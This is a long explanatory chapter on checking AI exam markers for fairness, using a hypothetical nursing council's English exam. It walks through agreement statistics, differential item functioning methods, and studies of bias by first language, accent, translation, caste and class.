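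A more recent statistic, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, adjusts for random error in examiners' marks. Suppose examiners' marks have a variance of 125, of which 25 is random error, so the true scores have a variance of 100. Suppose also that the average squared gap between the AI's marks and an examiner's is 60. The examiner's error accounts for 25 of that, so the AI's average squared error against the true score is 35. The statistic is 1 − 35/100, or 0.65, whereas a direct comparison with the examiner's marks would give 1 − 60/125, or 0.52. The certifier needs two independent human marks on at least some answers to estimate the variance of the examiners' random error.

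Certifiers can also ask several experts to settle the largest disagreements. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) describe results from their company, No More Marking, which asks judges to choose the better of two pupils' essays. Two people agree about 85% of the time, and the AI agrees with people 82% to 83% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.70 and 0.65. Christodoulou reviewed the biggest disagreements and found that most came from a person pressing the wrong button or misreading poor handwriting. The company sells AI judging, so an outside panel should do such a review without knowing which choice was the AI's. Nobody has done this for the physics exam, so the 1.8-point gap could mean that the AI was generous or that the assistants were strict.

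Human errors have the advantage of differing between examiners. With 50 examiners, a severe one harms only some nurses, and a nurse who appeals can get an independent opinion. If one AI marks everyone, its severity affects every borderline nurse, and running it again on appeal is likely to repeat the mistake. But once the council finds a constant AI error, it can correct it for everyone, while it would have to estimate the severity of 50 examiners separately.

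Adding examiners cannot remove a prejudice they all share, such as marking down an unfamiliar accent. For that, the council needs a criterion outside the marking. It could use scores on other tests, as Duolingo does when it cites a comparison of more than 7,000 score reports in which its scores correlated with those of TOEFL and IELTS, but those tests may have the same faults. For handover notes, the council could check the marks more directly by giving each note to several experienced nurses who have never met its writer, asking what they would do next for the patient, and counting the dangerous mistakes. If the AI's marks predicted those mistakes better than the examiners' marks did, the council would have good reason to trust the AI where the two disagree.

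## Differential item functioning across languages

The nurses who take the council's exam speak different first languages, so the council also needs to know whether the exam works the same way for all of them. An AI marker can agree well with examiners overall and still mark one language group too harshly. A question can also be harder for one group for reasons unrelated to the English nurses need on a ward.

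### Impact and DIF

*Impact* is a difference between groups' average scores, whatever its cause. For example, Michalowski, Cardwell and colleagues (2025) report in Duolingo's *Demographic and Score Properties of Test Takers* that German speakers who took the Duolingo test between July 2024 and June 2025 averaged 132 on its 10–160 scale, while Japanese speakers averaged 90. They warn that such gaps don't show bias. People choose this test for reasons such as price and visa rules, so its candidates don't represent everyone who speaks their language. Some groups also study English for longer at school or have a first language closer to it.

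*Differential item functioning* (DIF) occurs when equally able candidates from different groups have different chances of getting a question right, so researchers have to match candidates on ability before they compare groups. Suppose weak candidates get a question right 40% of the time and strong ones 80% of the time, whatever their mother tongue. If one language group has 50 weak and 150 strong candidates and another has 150 weak and 50 strong, the first group gets the question right 70% of the time and the second 50%. This gap of 20 percentage points is impact, not DIF, because equally able candidates do equally well in both groups. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF for people who develop conceptual tests, illustrates with real data that groups' total scores can differ significantly even when no question is biased.

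The same comparison works for any groups that a certifier can identify, including castes and social classes.

### The Mantel-Haenszel statistic

In psychometrics, the focal group is the group that a question might disadvantage, and the reference group is the comparison group. Suppose 400 nurses answer one question on the council's exam, and the council sorts them into two bands by total score.

| Ability band | Group | Right | Wrong |
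|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reference | 40 | 60 |
| Low | Focal | 30 | 70 |
| High | Reference | 80 | 20 |
| High | Focal | 70 | 30 |

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into a single odds ratio, α. In each band, let A and B be the numbers of reference candidates who were right and wrong, C and D the same for focal candidates, and N the total. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum AD/N}{\sum BC/N} = \frac{(40 \times 70)/200 + (80 \times 30)/200}{(60 \times 30)/200 + (20 \times 70)/200} = \frac{14 + 12}{9 + 7} = 1.625$$

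The odds of a right answer are about 1.6 times as high for a reference nurse as for a focal nurse of similar ability. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

Odds ratios are awkward to compare, because 2 and 0.5 are equally large effects in opposite directions. ETS therefore converts them to a symmetrical scale:

$$\text{MH D-DIF} = -2.35 \ln \alpha = -2.35 \times 0.486 \approx -1.14$$

The minus sign means the question is harder for the focal group, under the convention in the ETS work that Dorans (2017) reviews in *Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness*. ETS treats absolute values below 1 as negligible, from 1 to 1.5 as moderate, and above 1.5 as large, so this question has moderate DIF.

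The result can also be expressed as a difference in difficulty. In the two-parameter model, ln α is the question's discrimination multiplied by the difference in its difficulty between the groups. If the discrimination is 1.5, the question is 0.32 standard deviations harder for the focal group, or 3.2 points on the nurses' score scale.

Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* applies the method to a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On one question, the male students' success rate was 7.6 percentage points higher, but the D-DIF after matching was only −0.51. On another, the gap was 11.4 points and the D-DIF was −1.45, just short of the threshold for large DIF. Three questions had moderate DIF, and the other 28 had negligible DIF.

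Chance can affect these labels. In the nurses' example, the usual significance test gives a p-value of about 0.04. With half as many nurses and the same percentages, it would give 0.16, and the council could not rule out chance. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule ETS used for large DIF often failed to detect it even in large samples. Part of the reason is that a question whose true value is exactly 1.5 will produce an estimate below 1.5 about half the time.

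A stricter rule for flagging questions catches fewer sound ones but misses more faulty ones. ACT's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* therefore supports a compromise in which reviewers examine questions with slight or moderate DIF and approve them if they find no cause for bias in the content.

### Logistic regression and adaptive tests

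The Mantel-Haenszel method works poorly when a question favours one group at low ability and the other at high ability. Suppose a question has average difficulty for both groups but a discrimination of 1.5 in the reference group and 0.6 in the focal group. At one standard deviation above average ability, 82% of reference candidates and 65% of focal candidates get it right. At one standard deviation below, 18% and 35% do. The method combines these opposite differences into a single odds ratio, where they largely cancel.

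Logistic regression can separate them. It models the log odds of a right answer as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\theta + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 \theta G$$

where θ is ability and G is 1 for focal candidates and 0 for the rest. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, the question is harder or easier for the focal group by the same amount at every ability. This is uniform DIF, and in the nurses' example β₂ would be about −0.49. If β₃ differs from zero, the size of the effect depends on ability.

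On adaptive tests, researchers match candidates on estimated ability rather than the number of correct answers. The software gives stronger candidates harder questions, so nearly everyone gets about half of them right.

The ability estimate used to detect differential item functioning (DIF) includes the answers to any faulty questions. A common remedy is to estimate ability, flag the questions with DIF, re-estimate ability after allowing for them, and repeat until the list of flagged questions stops changing. Zwick found that cleaning the matching score this way improves detection when most of the DIF runs against the same group, but can make it worse when the effects are balanced. She recommends cleaning the score when the likely pattern is unknown.

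### A penalty on every task

Cleaning the matching score helps only if some tasks are sound. Suppose the exam has five equally weighted tasks and the AI marker wrongly takes 5 points off one of them for every focal nurse. Each focal nurse's average drops by 1 point, so the analysis matches her with a reference nurse whose English is 1 point weaker. She then appears to score 4 points lower than her match on the faulty task and 1 point higher on each of the others. The analysis understates the fault by 1 point but still identifies the right task.

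Now suppose the marker takes 5 points off each of the five tasks. The focal-group nurse's average drops by 5 points, so she is matched with a reference nurse whose English is 5 points weaker, and the two get the same marks on every task. The apparent penalty on a task is the true penalty minus the average penalty, here 5 − 5 = 0. If the focal group's true scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, about 19% of its members fail even though their English is good enough, and the problem doesn't show up in any DIF statistic.

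The loss does appear in the group's average score, where it looks exactly like weaker English. Briggs considers this the fundamental problem with DIF analysis, because if every question is biased, no matching score from the test itself can separate bias from impact. Assuming that some questions are unbiased was reasonable when many people wrote and marked them, but it is less safe when one model marks every written and spoken answer.

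The council therefore needs to match candidates on a score that the marker has not influenced. The easiest to obtain is the score on reading and listening questions with fixed answers, but language groups differ in their strongest skills. On the Duolingo test, Swedish speakers average 136 in speaking and 120 in reading, while Vietnamese speakers average 90 and 98. Matching on reading would make even an accurate speaking marker look generous to Swedish speakers and harsh to Vietnamese speakers.

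A better criterion for writing is a second mark from examiners who see typed notes without names, although examiners have their own biases. The council could double-mark 200 notes from each language group and check whether the AI marks one group more harshly than another, relative to the examiners. If the differences between the AI's and an examiner's marks on individual notes have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average difference for each group would be accurate to within about 0.8 points.

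### Essays from 11 language groups

Researchers have made this kind of comparison with TOEFL essays in two studies. In the earlier one, Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) trained GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, on marked essays and tested it on 880 others, 220 each from speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model marked all four groups more leniently than the examiners did, and German speakers most leniently, by 0.29 standard deviations. It met ETS's thresholds only for Spanish speakers. Some groups had as few as four essays at a given level, and the model had trained on essays from the same groups and on the same topics.

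*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, July 2026) extended this work to 12,100 essays, with 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages. A version of Google's open model Gemma 3, trained on 480 marked essays on other topics, gave each essay a mark from 0.5 to 5. ETS examiners had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Gayed compared the AI's marks within each band, and the second column below shows the average results in standard deviations.

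| First language | AI mark relative to other essays in the same band | Share of essays that examiners rated high |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61% |
| French | +0.32 | 42% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 42% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 36% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 32% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23% |

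Essays by speakers of the four European languages got higher marks than essays by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers, by 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high. The languages also ranked in much the same order in all three bands.

The differences were large enough to change the band an essay received. Of the essays that examiners rated high, the AI put 48% of those by Japanese speakers in the medium band, compared with 14% of those by German speakers. Of the essays that examiners rated low, it put 51% of the European group's in the medium band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

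Gayed ruled out the explanation that the AI gave higher marks to speakers of the languages most common in its training data. It had trained on 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet it marked Korean speakers down and Spanish speakers up.

The cause is still uncertain, because essays in the same band are not necessarily equally good. The high band runs from 4 to 5, and a group with many excellent writers will have more essays near the top of it. The table gives this explanation some support, since the AI's relative mark and the share of essays that examiners rated high have a correlation of 0.94 across the 11 languages.

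The breadth of the bands probably explains only part of the AI's gap. If the quality of each region's essays follows a bell curve, the shares in the three bands imply true gaps between the European and East Asian groups of about 0.02 points in the low band, 0.09 in the medium and 0.21 in the high. In the low and medium bands, the AI's gap was much larger. Examiners' errors would account for some of the remainder. Few Japanese speakers write at the high level, so a Japanese speaker in the high band is more likely than a German speaker to have been placed there by a generous examiner.

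Gayed's other explanation, which would be real bias, is that the AI responds to habits of organisation or phrasing that writers carry over from their first language and that ETS's criteria do not penalise. Two different models marked German speakers up, which suggests that the cause is not specific to one model, but the breadth of the bands could affect both studies. ETS's unpublished original half-point marks, or a fresh marking of a sample, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

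### Weak language in a physics answer

Language should not affect the mark in a physics test. Feser and Tschisgale tested whether it does in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (July 2026). They used 116 short explanations, written in German by 14- and 15-year-olds in Hamburg, of why an astronaut in space can't hear a shouting colleague until their helmets touch. The correct explanation is that sound can travel through the helmets but not through a vacuum.

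An expert had given each explanation two marks, one from 0 to 2 for the physics and one from 0 to 4 for the language. The language mark covered vocabulary and sentence structure but not spelling. A second expert independently marked about a third of the explanations and agreed closely with the first. Eleven AI markers then marked the physics. Nine were classifiers trained on the experts' marks, and two were the language models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which received the marking scheme as instructions.

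The AI's mark matched the expert's for 67% to 78% of explanations. All 11 markers were more likely to mark the physics too low when the language was weaker, although the effect was statistically significant for only five. Each step down in language quality multiplied the odds of too low a mark by 1.3 to 3.9. A marker that marked 15% of explanations too low at one level of language would mark 19% to 41% too low at the level below.

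The comparison controlled for the expert's physics mark, which matters because an explanation the expert marked 0 can't be marked too low, and one the expert marked 2 can't be marked too high. GPT-4.1 was the most severe marker, with 23% of its marks too low and 4.5% too high.

The physics marks came from an expert rather than the AI, so the study could find a bias present in all of the AI's marking. But the study was small and used only one question, and the expert may also have missed good physics in badly written answers. Earlier research found that teachers also underrate poorly worded explanations, so sending every doubtful answer to a teacher might not help. Other evidence on AI is mixed. Feser and Tschisgale cite one study in which language models gave more weight to language than human markers did, and another that found no difference in the accuracy of content marks between native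 and non-native writers. Feser and Tschisgale propose an experiment that changes only the wording of answers and not the physics, which would give much firmer evidence of cause.

### When language is part of the competence

A question has DIF when equally able people from different groups perform differently on it. Whether this is unfair depends on what the test is meant to measure. In the nurses' exam, a Spanish speaker may do unusually well on a question about the word "haematoma" because the Spanish word is almost the same. The question has DIF, but the nurse knows the word and needs it on the ward. Duolingo points out that Indian candidates may have more to say about a picture of cricket than equally proficient Europeans. Nurses don't need to know about cricket, so the council should replace such a picture.

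The same feature of an answer can therefore deserve different treatment in different exams.

| Feature of the answer | In the nurses' English exam | In a physics exam |
|---|---|---|
| A grammar slip that leaves the meaning clear | A small deduction at most | No deduction |
| A slip that changes the dose in a handover | A large deduction, because a patient could come to harm | A deduction only if the physics becomes wrong |
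| An accent that colleagues and patients understand | No deduction | No deduction |
| An accent that they often misunderstand | A deduction for speaking | No deduction, and a chance to answer in writing |

Liu and Bradley, in *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment*, compared pupils who were still learning English with other pupils. Three statistical methods flagged the same 10 questions, all of which favoured the pupils who weren't learning English. Since a mathematics test should not measure English, reviewers have reason to check whether complicated wording made those questions harder for English learners.

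A test can also be unfair without any DIF. If one region's nursing schools teach no English, its nurses will do worse on every question, and the scores will accurately reflect the effects of unequal teaching.

### Duolingo's checks

Duolingo looks for questions whose difficulty varies with gender, nationality, age or other background among equally proficient candidates. It tests these characteristics separately and together, since the combined analysis helps avoid false alarms. For example, a question might seem harder for Korean speakers only because those who answered it were younger than other candidates. The company also checks whether questions with images are harder on small screens. *Ensuring Fairness of Human- and AI-Generated Test Items* (2023), by Duolingo researchers Belzak, Naismith and Burstein, also considers AI-written questions.

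According to Naismith and colleagues, psychometricians and subject experts review each flagged question. They keep it if they judge the difference fair and relevant to English, or too small to affect scores unduly. They revise or retire it if the effect is large and has no good justification. An undated Duolingo blog post describes a stricter rule, under which the company retires a flagged question before experts examine it.

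Naismith and colleagues don't report how many questions the company has flagged, kept or retired, or which groups the flagged questions affected. An auditor would need this information, which isn't public, because the description of the procedure would be the same whether it flagged no questions or a fifth of the pool.

The blog post says Duolingo matches candidates on their overall score, which averages reading, writing, listening and speaking. Suppose the AI markers scored one group 8 points too low in both writing and speaking. The group's overall score would drop by 4 points, so after matching, its writing and speaking would seem only 4 points too low, and its reading and listening 4 points too high. Reviewers might well conclude that these candidates were simply better at understanding English than at producing it.

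### Small language groups

In the year to June 2025, 117 language groups each accounted for at least 30 sittings of the Duolingo test, and 30 more, including speakers of Samoan, Maltese and Guarani, each accounted for fewer. Thirty sittings are enough for Duolingo to publish an average but far too few to check individual questions. Nepali speakers, the tenth-largest group, accounted for only 2.7% of sittings, so if 1,000 people answered a question, about 27 would speak Nepali. An estimated D-DIF of −1.14 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −2.9 to +0.7, which includes both severe DIF against Nepali speakers and no DIF.

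Adaptive tests with very large pools make this worse, because few candidates see any one question. A certifier can combine data from many sittings, as Zwick suggests, or group the questions that a model wrote from the same instructions and test them together. The second approach suits AI-written tests well, because a flaw in the instructions could affect hundreds of questions. Combining languages is riskier. In Gayed's study, the results for German and Italian differ by more than half a standard deviation, although both languages are European.

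Checking the marker is much easier than checking questions, because a single marker scores everyone's writing. The council could use any 60 notes by speakers of a small language, whatever the questions. Under the earlier assumption about differences between the AI and an examiner, they would be enough to estimate the marker's average severity towards that group to within about 1.5 points.

The certifier must also know each candidate's first language. Duolingo's question about first language has been optional since May 2025. Candidates who didn't answer it averaged 103, compared with 111 for all candidates, so they are not a random sample. If speakers of one language were especially likely to leave the question blank, the DIF analysis could miss a problem that affected them.

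### Accents and speech recognition

Speech adds another place where bias can enter. In many systems, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and the marker works from the text. If a nurse says "fifteen milligrams" and every colleague hears it correctly, but the recogniser writes "fifty", the marker will register a dangerous error that she didn't make. If the recogniser garbles enough words, her marks for grammar and vocabulary will also drop.

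Duolingo treats pronunciation as part of speaking ability, which is reasonable in a test of spoken English, but the speech recogniser's confidence score for its transcript is a doubtful measure of pronunciation.

The company's averages by first language show large differences in the pattern of skills.

| First language | Speaking | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 90 | 107 |
| Japanese | 83 | 92 |
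| Mandarin | 99 | 107 |
| German | 137 | 133 |
| Swedish | 136 | 129 |
| Punjabi | 114 | 104 |

Vietnamese speakers score on average 17 points lower in speaking than in writing, while Punjabi speakers score 10 points higher. The Vietnamese pattern could come from schools that teach mainly reading and writing, or from a speech recogniser that is less accurate with Vietnamese accents. These differences in average scores are what psychometricians call impact, and they aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

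An experiment could show whether the speech recogniser is biased against a language group. The nursing council would take 100 recordings from each group, have people transcribe them, and run the marker on both the human and the automatic transcripts. If one group's marks rose by 5 points with human transcripts and another's by 1, the recogniser would be lowering the first group's marks by 4 points more than the second's. Ward nurses would also listen to each recording once and write down what they understood. If they understood both groups equally well, the 4-point difference would be construct-irrelevant variance, and the council should correct the recogniser or stop using its output. A marker that processes the sound directly has no transcript to replace, but the council could still compare its pronunciation marks with what the nurses understood.

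### Translated versions of one test

So far, everyone has taken the exam in the same language, but the nursing council might also test clinical knowledge and let nurses take that exam in whichever official language they trained in. A model can now translate hundreds of questions in minutes, but even a good translation can change a question's difficulty. A question that asks what "hypertension" means tests medical vocabulary in English. In German, the everyday word is *Bluthochdruck*, literally "blood high pressure", so the question contains the answer.

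*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) measured differential item functioning (DIF) in translated benchmarks, with language models as the test-takers. On a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages, an average of 48% of the questions had significant DIF compared with the English version. On a broader set of multiple-choice questions, the average was 32%, reaching 69% for Swahili. Across both sets, a question's difficulty changed enough to shift the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points.

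These percentages don't apply to people. Models' training data contains far less Swahili than English, but a nurse who grew up speaking Swahili and trained in it doesn't have that disadvantage. The results are a good reason not to use models as stand-in candidates when checking translations, because the models' weaknesses in a language would look like faults in the questions.

Comparisons between language versions can miss a translation effect that runs through every question, just as they can miss a marker that penalises every task. To put two language versions on one scale, psychometricians usually assume that certain translated questions, the anchors, are equally hard in both, and treat any difference in performance on them as a difference between the groups. If translation made every question slightly easier, the anchors would be easier too, and the nurses who took the translated version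 would appear to know more.

Here the outside criterion could be nurses fluent in both languages. The council could have 200 of them take both versions, half starting with each. If the difference between a nurse's two scores has a standard deviation of 6 points, the average difference would be accurate to within about 0.8 points. The council should recruit equal numbers who trained in each language, because a nurse who learned pharmacology in English may find the English version easier even if the translation is perfect.

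## Caste and class in experiments and field data

The nursing council can ask candidates for their first language, and most will answer. Questions about caste and social class are more sensitive, and a certifier that never asks them cannot compare results between those groups. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on experiments in which they attach different names or backgrounds to the same piece of work and see whether the judgement changes.

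Caste is a system of hereditary groups, ranked by status, that still shapes life in much of South Asia. Hindu tradition has four broad ranks: Brahmins, Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras. Below them it placed the people it treated as untouchable, many of whom now call themselves Dalits. The Indian government reserves college places and public jobs for three official caste categories: Scheduled Castes (mainly Dalits), Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. Everyone else is in the General category. These categories are very broad, since India has more than 3,000 castes and subcastes, according to Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*

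### Why these groups are hard to audit

Certifiers often have no record of a candidate's caste or class. India is a partial exception, because its schools keep detailed records of pupils' caste (Hanna and Linden, 2012, *Discrimination in Grading*) and its public engineering colleges use the official categories for admission. Class has no single agreed measure. Researchers use parents' income, parents' education or the type of school, and candidates may not know their parents' income.

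An auditor without caste labels could guess caste from surnames, many of which belong to a particular caste. Suppose that 20 of every 100 nurses belong to a Scheduled Caste, and that a list of surnames picks out 14 of them along with 8 of the other 80. Scheduled Caste nurses then make up 64% of the 22 people on the list and 8% of the 78 people off it. If the AI marker takes 5 points off every Scheduled Caste nurse, the average loss differs between the two groups by only 5 × (0.64 − 0.08), or 2.8 points, so the auditor would see little more than half of the penalty.

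Caste is also correlated with schooling. *Discrimination by Teachers* (Ramachandran, Rustagi and Soldani, 2025) cites national surveys in which Scheduled Caste Indians aged 15 to 49 averaged 6.9 years of education, against 9.8 for the General category. Among children aged 8 to 11, 48% of those from Scheduled Castes could read a paragraph, against 64% of those from the General category. Families with more money and status are more likely to send their children to schools that teach in English, so language of instruction is correlated with both caste and class. If Scheduled Caste nurses score lower on the council's exam, the cause could be weaker schooling, training in Hindi, or a biased marker, and average scores alone can't show which.

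### What human markers do when they know the caste

Hanna and Linden removed this overlap by assigning caste at random. In April 2007 they held an exam competition in mathematics, Hindi and art for 69 children aged 7 to 14 in an Indian city. The best child in each of two age groups won 2,500 rupees, more than half of the parents' average monthly income, so the marks mattered.

The researchers photocopied the scripts with the children's details removed. They gave each copy a cover sheet with a randomly chosen name, sex, age and caste, then paid 120 local teachers to mark 25 copies each. The teachers had to enter these details on a mark list, which ensured that they read them. Because caste was assigned at random, a systematic difference in marks between castes would have to come from the teachers.

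Scripts with a lower-caste cover sheet scored 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations below those with a high-caste one, depending on the controls used. In the researchers' preferred analysis the gap was 0.08, or about 1.5 percentage points on the exam. Children who were actually from lower castes scored 0.41 standard deviations below high-caste children, so the penalty was about a fifth of that gap. The sex and age assigned on the cover sheet made no difference. "High caste" meant Brahmin, and "lower caste" meant Kshatriya, Vaishya or Shudra, so the main result is only indirect evidence about Dalits.

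The penalty was largest at the start of a teacher's pile, at 0.22 standard deviations, and had almost gone by the 25th script. Hanna and Linden infer that teachers used caste as a clue to where a child would probably rank, and relied on it less once they had seen how the marks were falling. An AI model that marks each answer in a fresh session has no earlier marks to go on, so if it used caste as a clue, there would be no reason to expect the penalty to fade.

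The penalty for lower-caste scripts was about as large in mathematics as in art, because teachers gave partial credit freely even on questions with right or wrong answers. Lower-caste teachers caused nearly all of the penalty. They marked lower-caste scripts down by 0.21 standard deviations, while high-caste teachers marked them down by a statistically insignificant 0.02, so a certifier could not have removed this bias by recruiting more lower-caste examiners.

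Ramachandran and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,733 teachers from three northern states, most of them from the General category. Each teacher marked a Hindi answer and an English answer by the same imaginary fifth-class pupil, aged about ten. The researchers varied only the surname, which signalled either a Scheduled Caste or the General category, and the quality of the answers. Strong answers received similar marks under either surname, but weak answers received marks 0.29 standard deviations lower under a Scheduled Caste surname. This gap disappeared among teachers who had first watched two short animations about doctors facing prejudice.

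An audit that swapped surnames only on good answers would therefore have found nothing. The nurses' exam has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so a penalty of 0.29 standard deviations is 2.9 points. If an AI marker applied it around the pass mark, about 11 in every 100 nurses from the affected group would fail when they should have passed. The council should run its swaps on borderline answers, where a small penalty changes the result.

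### Swapping names in front of an AI

An identity-swap experiment on an AI system is easy to run, because researchers can submit the same answer hundreds of times under different names. But a search of arXiv found no studies from 2025 onwards of how AI marking varies by caste. The closest experiments concern hiring.

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) took 50 transcripts of practice job interviews with Indian students and made eight versions of each, differing only in the candidate's name, which signalled male or female, North or South Indian, and upper or lower caste. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated each version on four qualities, including how employable the candidate seemed. Caste and region had no statistically significant effect on any rating. Gender had small effects on two ratings, but they were no longer significant in a stricter follow-up test.

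A November 2026 audit, *Can AI Judge You?* by Roy, Majumdar and Deb, used newer models to score résumés for 14 jobs in India. The researchers took two sets of surnames from a 2011 government census of caste and economic status, one associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes and the other for comparison. They made 80 versions of each résumé with different names. None of the four models showed a significant overall difference between the two sets, either in scores out of 100 or in who made the shortlist.

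Individual scores could still differ sharply. For one computing job, a model gave 85 to both Pooja Nadar, whose surname was in the Scheduled group, and Pooja Duraisamy, whose surname was not. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from the résumé, Nadar scored 55 and Duraisamy 78. The gap was reversed for a legal job, where Sneha Yadav, whose surname the researchers associated with the reserved categories, scored 78 and Sneha Jha scored 55. Roy and colleagues picked these cases out of thousands of scores, so they are evidence that a system with no average bias can still move one person's score by more than 20 points for no good reason, but not evidence of caste bias. For a nurse near the pass mark, a shift that large is as harmful as bias, and a comparison of group averages would miss it.

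Other evidence on hiring is less reassuring. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 working paper by Zaveri and Shah in which language models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. The results may depend on the models, the names and the way the researchers asked for a judgement, so a certifier can't assume that a null result from someone else's system applies to its own.

A null result can also come from a small sample. Suppose the council marks the same handover note under two names, and the difference between the two marks has a standard deviation of 4 points. The council would need about 200 notes to have an 80% chance of detecting an average penalty of 0.8 points, the size Hanna and Linden found in teachers. With 50 notes, the penalty would have to be about 1.6 points for the council to have the same chance of detecting it. A non-significant result is not enough to rule out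 a penalty, so the council should decide in advance what size of penalty would be unacceptable and check that the confidence interval excludes it.

### When the model knows the caste

Language models associate castes with particular roles and traits when a task prompts them to. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 85 Indian castes, tribes, religions and regional groups. In one task, a model read a story about two people from different groups and had to choose one, for example as the likely winner of a scholarship. The story gave no reason to prefer either, so a consistent preference could come only from the model. The models repeatedly linked marginalised groups such as Dalits with bad outcomes.

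The models also underrepresent marginalized castes in the stories and names they invent. Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Dominant castes appeared far more often than their share of the population, even when the researchers asked for a different story each time. When Roy and colleagues asked the four newer models in the 2026 résumé audit to invent names for people in various occupations, only 8% to 11% of the surnames were associated with Scheduled Castes or Tribes, which make up about 29% of the population.

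Advice can also change with the user's stated identity. In *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), nine models answered questions about salaries, pay rises and freelance prices from imaginary Indian technology workers. The questions were identical except for one stated fact, such as the person's caste, religion, disability or home town. The answers differed by 20.2% on average, from 8% for the most consistent model to 38% for the least. Part of this may be instability, because the measure counts gaps in either direction, so a model that answered erratically would also score badly. The models also disagreed about which groups to favour.

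Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, studied tutoring, which is closer to an exam. They gave four models descriptions of imaginary students and asked for explanations of mathematics and science problems. Income affected the difficulty of the explanations in every model. In India, the student's language of instruction had the largest single effect. The reading difficulty of the explanations differed by as much as 2.55 school grades between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles. Simpler explanations aren't necessarily worse, but a simulated examiner that simplified its questions in this way in an oral exam would give some candidates fewer chances to show what they could do.

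These four studies are good evidence that a model could use caste or class if it had the information, but none of them concerns marking. A marker has an answer to judge, which should leave less room for guessing. As an obvious precaution, any certifier can easily keep names and backgrounds out of the marker's input.

### What a name swap cannot find

Interview transcripts still carry traces of a candidate's background after names are removed. Before swapping any names, Rao and colleagues compared interviews with Indian and British job seekers after replacing every name, city and employer with a placeholder. GPT-4o gave the Indian transcripts median ratings of 2 to 2.75 out of 5 and the British ones 2.75 to 3.25. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash also rated the Indian transcripts lower on three of the four qualities. After the researchers controlled for sentence length, vocabulary and similar features,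 British candidates still scored 0.44 points higher for employability and 0.83 higher for storytelling.

This gap doesn't prove bias either. The Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23 from one university, while half of the British ones were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. English was the British group's first language. The transcripts also came from speech recognition software, which can be less accurate with Indian accents. But names did not cause the gap, so the same researchers could not have detected it with their name-swap experiment.

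A marker may also work out a candidate's background from the writing. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested this in essay marking for gender and first language, but not caste. GPT-4o did not always make a guess from a student's essay, but when it did, it was right 86% to 96% of the time about gender and 75% to 87% of the time about whether the writer was a native English speaker. On some sets of essays, its marks for non-native writers were further from the human marks when it had correctly guessed that they were non-native. Recognising these writers may not have caused the extra error, because essays with the most obvious signs of a foreign language are both easier to recognise and harder to mark.

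In the nurses' exam, caste could affect scores even if the marker never identified it. Suppose the marker takes 3 points off notes with phrasing typical of nurses who trained in Hindi, and that 70% of Scheduled Caste nurses trained in Hindi but only 30% of other nurses did. The Scheduled Caste nurses would lose on average 3 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 1.2, points more than the others. Swapping the name on a note would not change its score, because the deduction depends on the phrasing. Whether the deduction is unfair depends on whether ward staff find the phrasing unclear.

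Each of these indirect routes needs its own test.

| Route | How it could affect a nurse's score | A test that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and phrasing | The marker prefers expressions taught in expensive schools | Write the same note in two styles that ward staff find equally clear, and mark both |
| Accent | The speech recogniser mishears nurses from rural areas | Compare marks based on human and automatic transcripts |
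| Topic knowledge | The simulated patient talks about a skiing holiday | Compare equally able nurses from different backgrounds on that conversation |
| Equipment | A cheap microphone or a shared room spoils the recording | Lend a random half of the nurses a good headset and a quiet room |

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the approach in the first row for mathematics, programming and essays. It gives the marker no label and changes only the writing style.

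Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, show how to measure the effect of style on real candidates' scores. They used persuasive essays by American pupils, scored from 1 to 6 by human markers. Pupils from better-off families scored 0.67 points higher on average. They had a language model rewrite each essay several times, changing the wording but keeping the arguments. They also trained a statistical model for each group of pupils on the human marks, to predict what score each rewritten version would get. They then compared the versions to estimate how much of the original gap came from the arguments and how much from the wording.

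They attributed 69% of the gap to content, 26% to style and 5% to differences in how essays from the two groups were scored. Style accounted for about 25% of the gap in grade 6 and over 40% in grade 11. The method assumes that the score is the sum of separate contributions from content and style, and that the rewrites preserve the arguments. A clumsy sentence can weaken an argument, so the split between content and style is less clear than the percentages make it appear.

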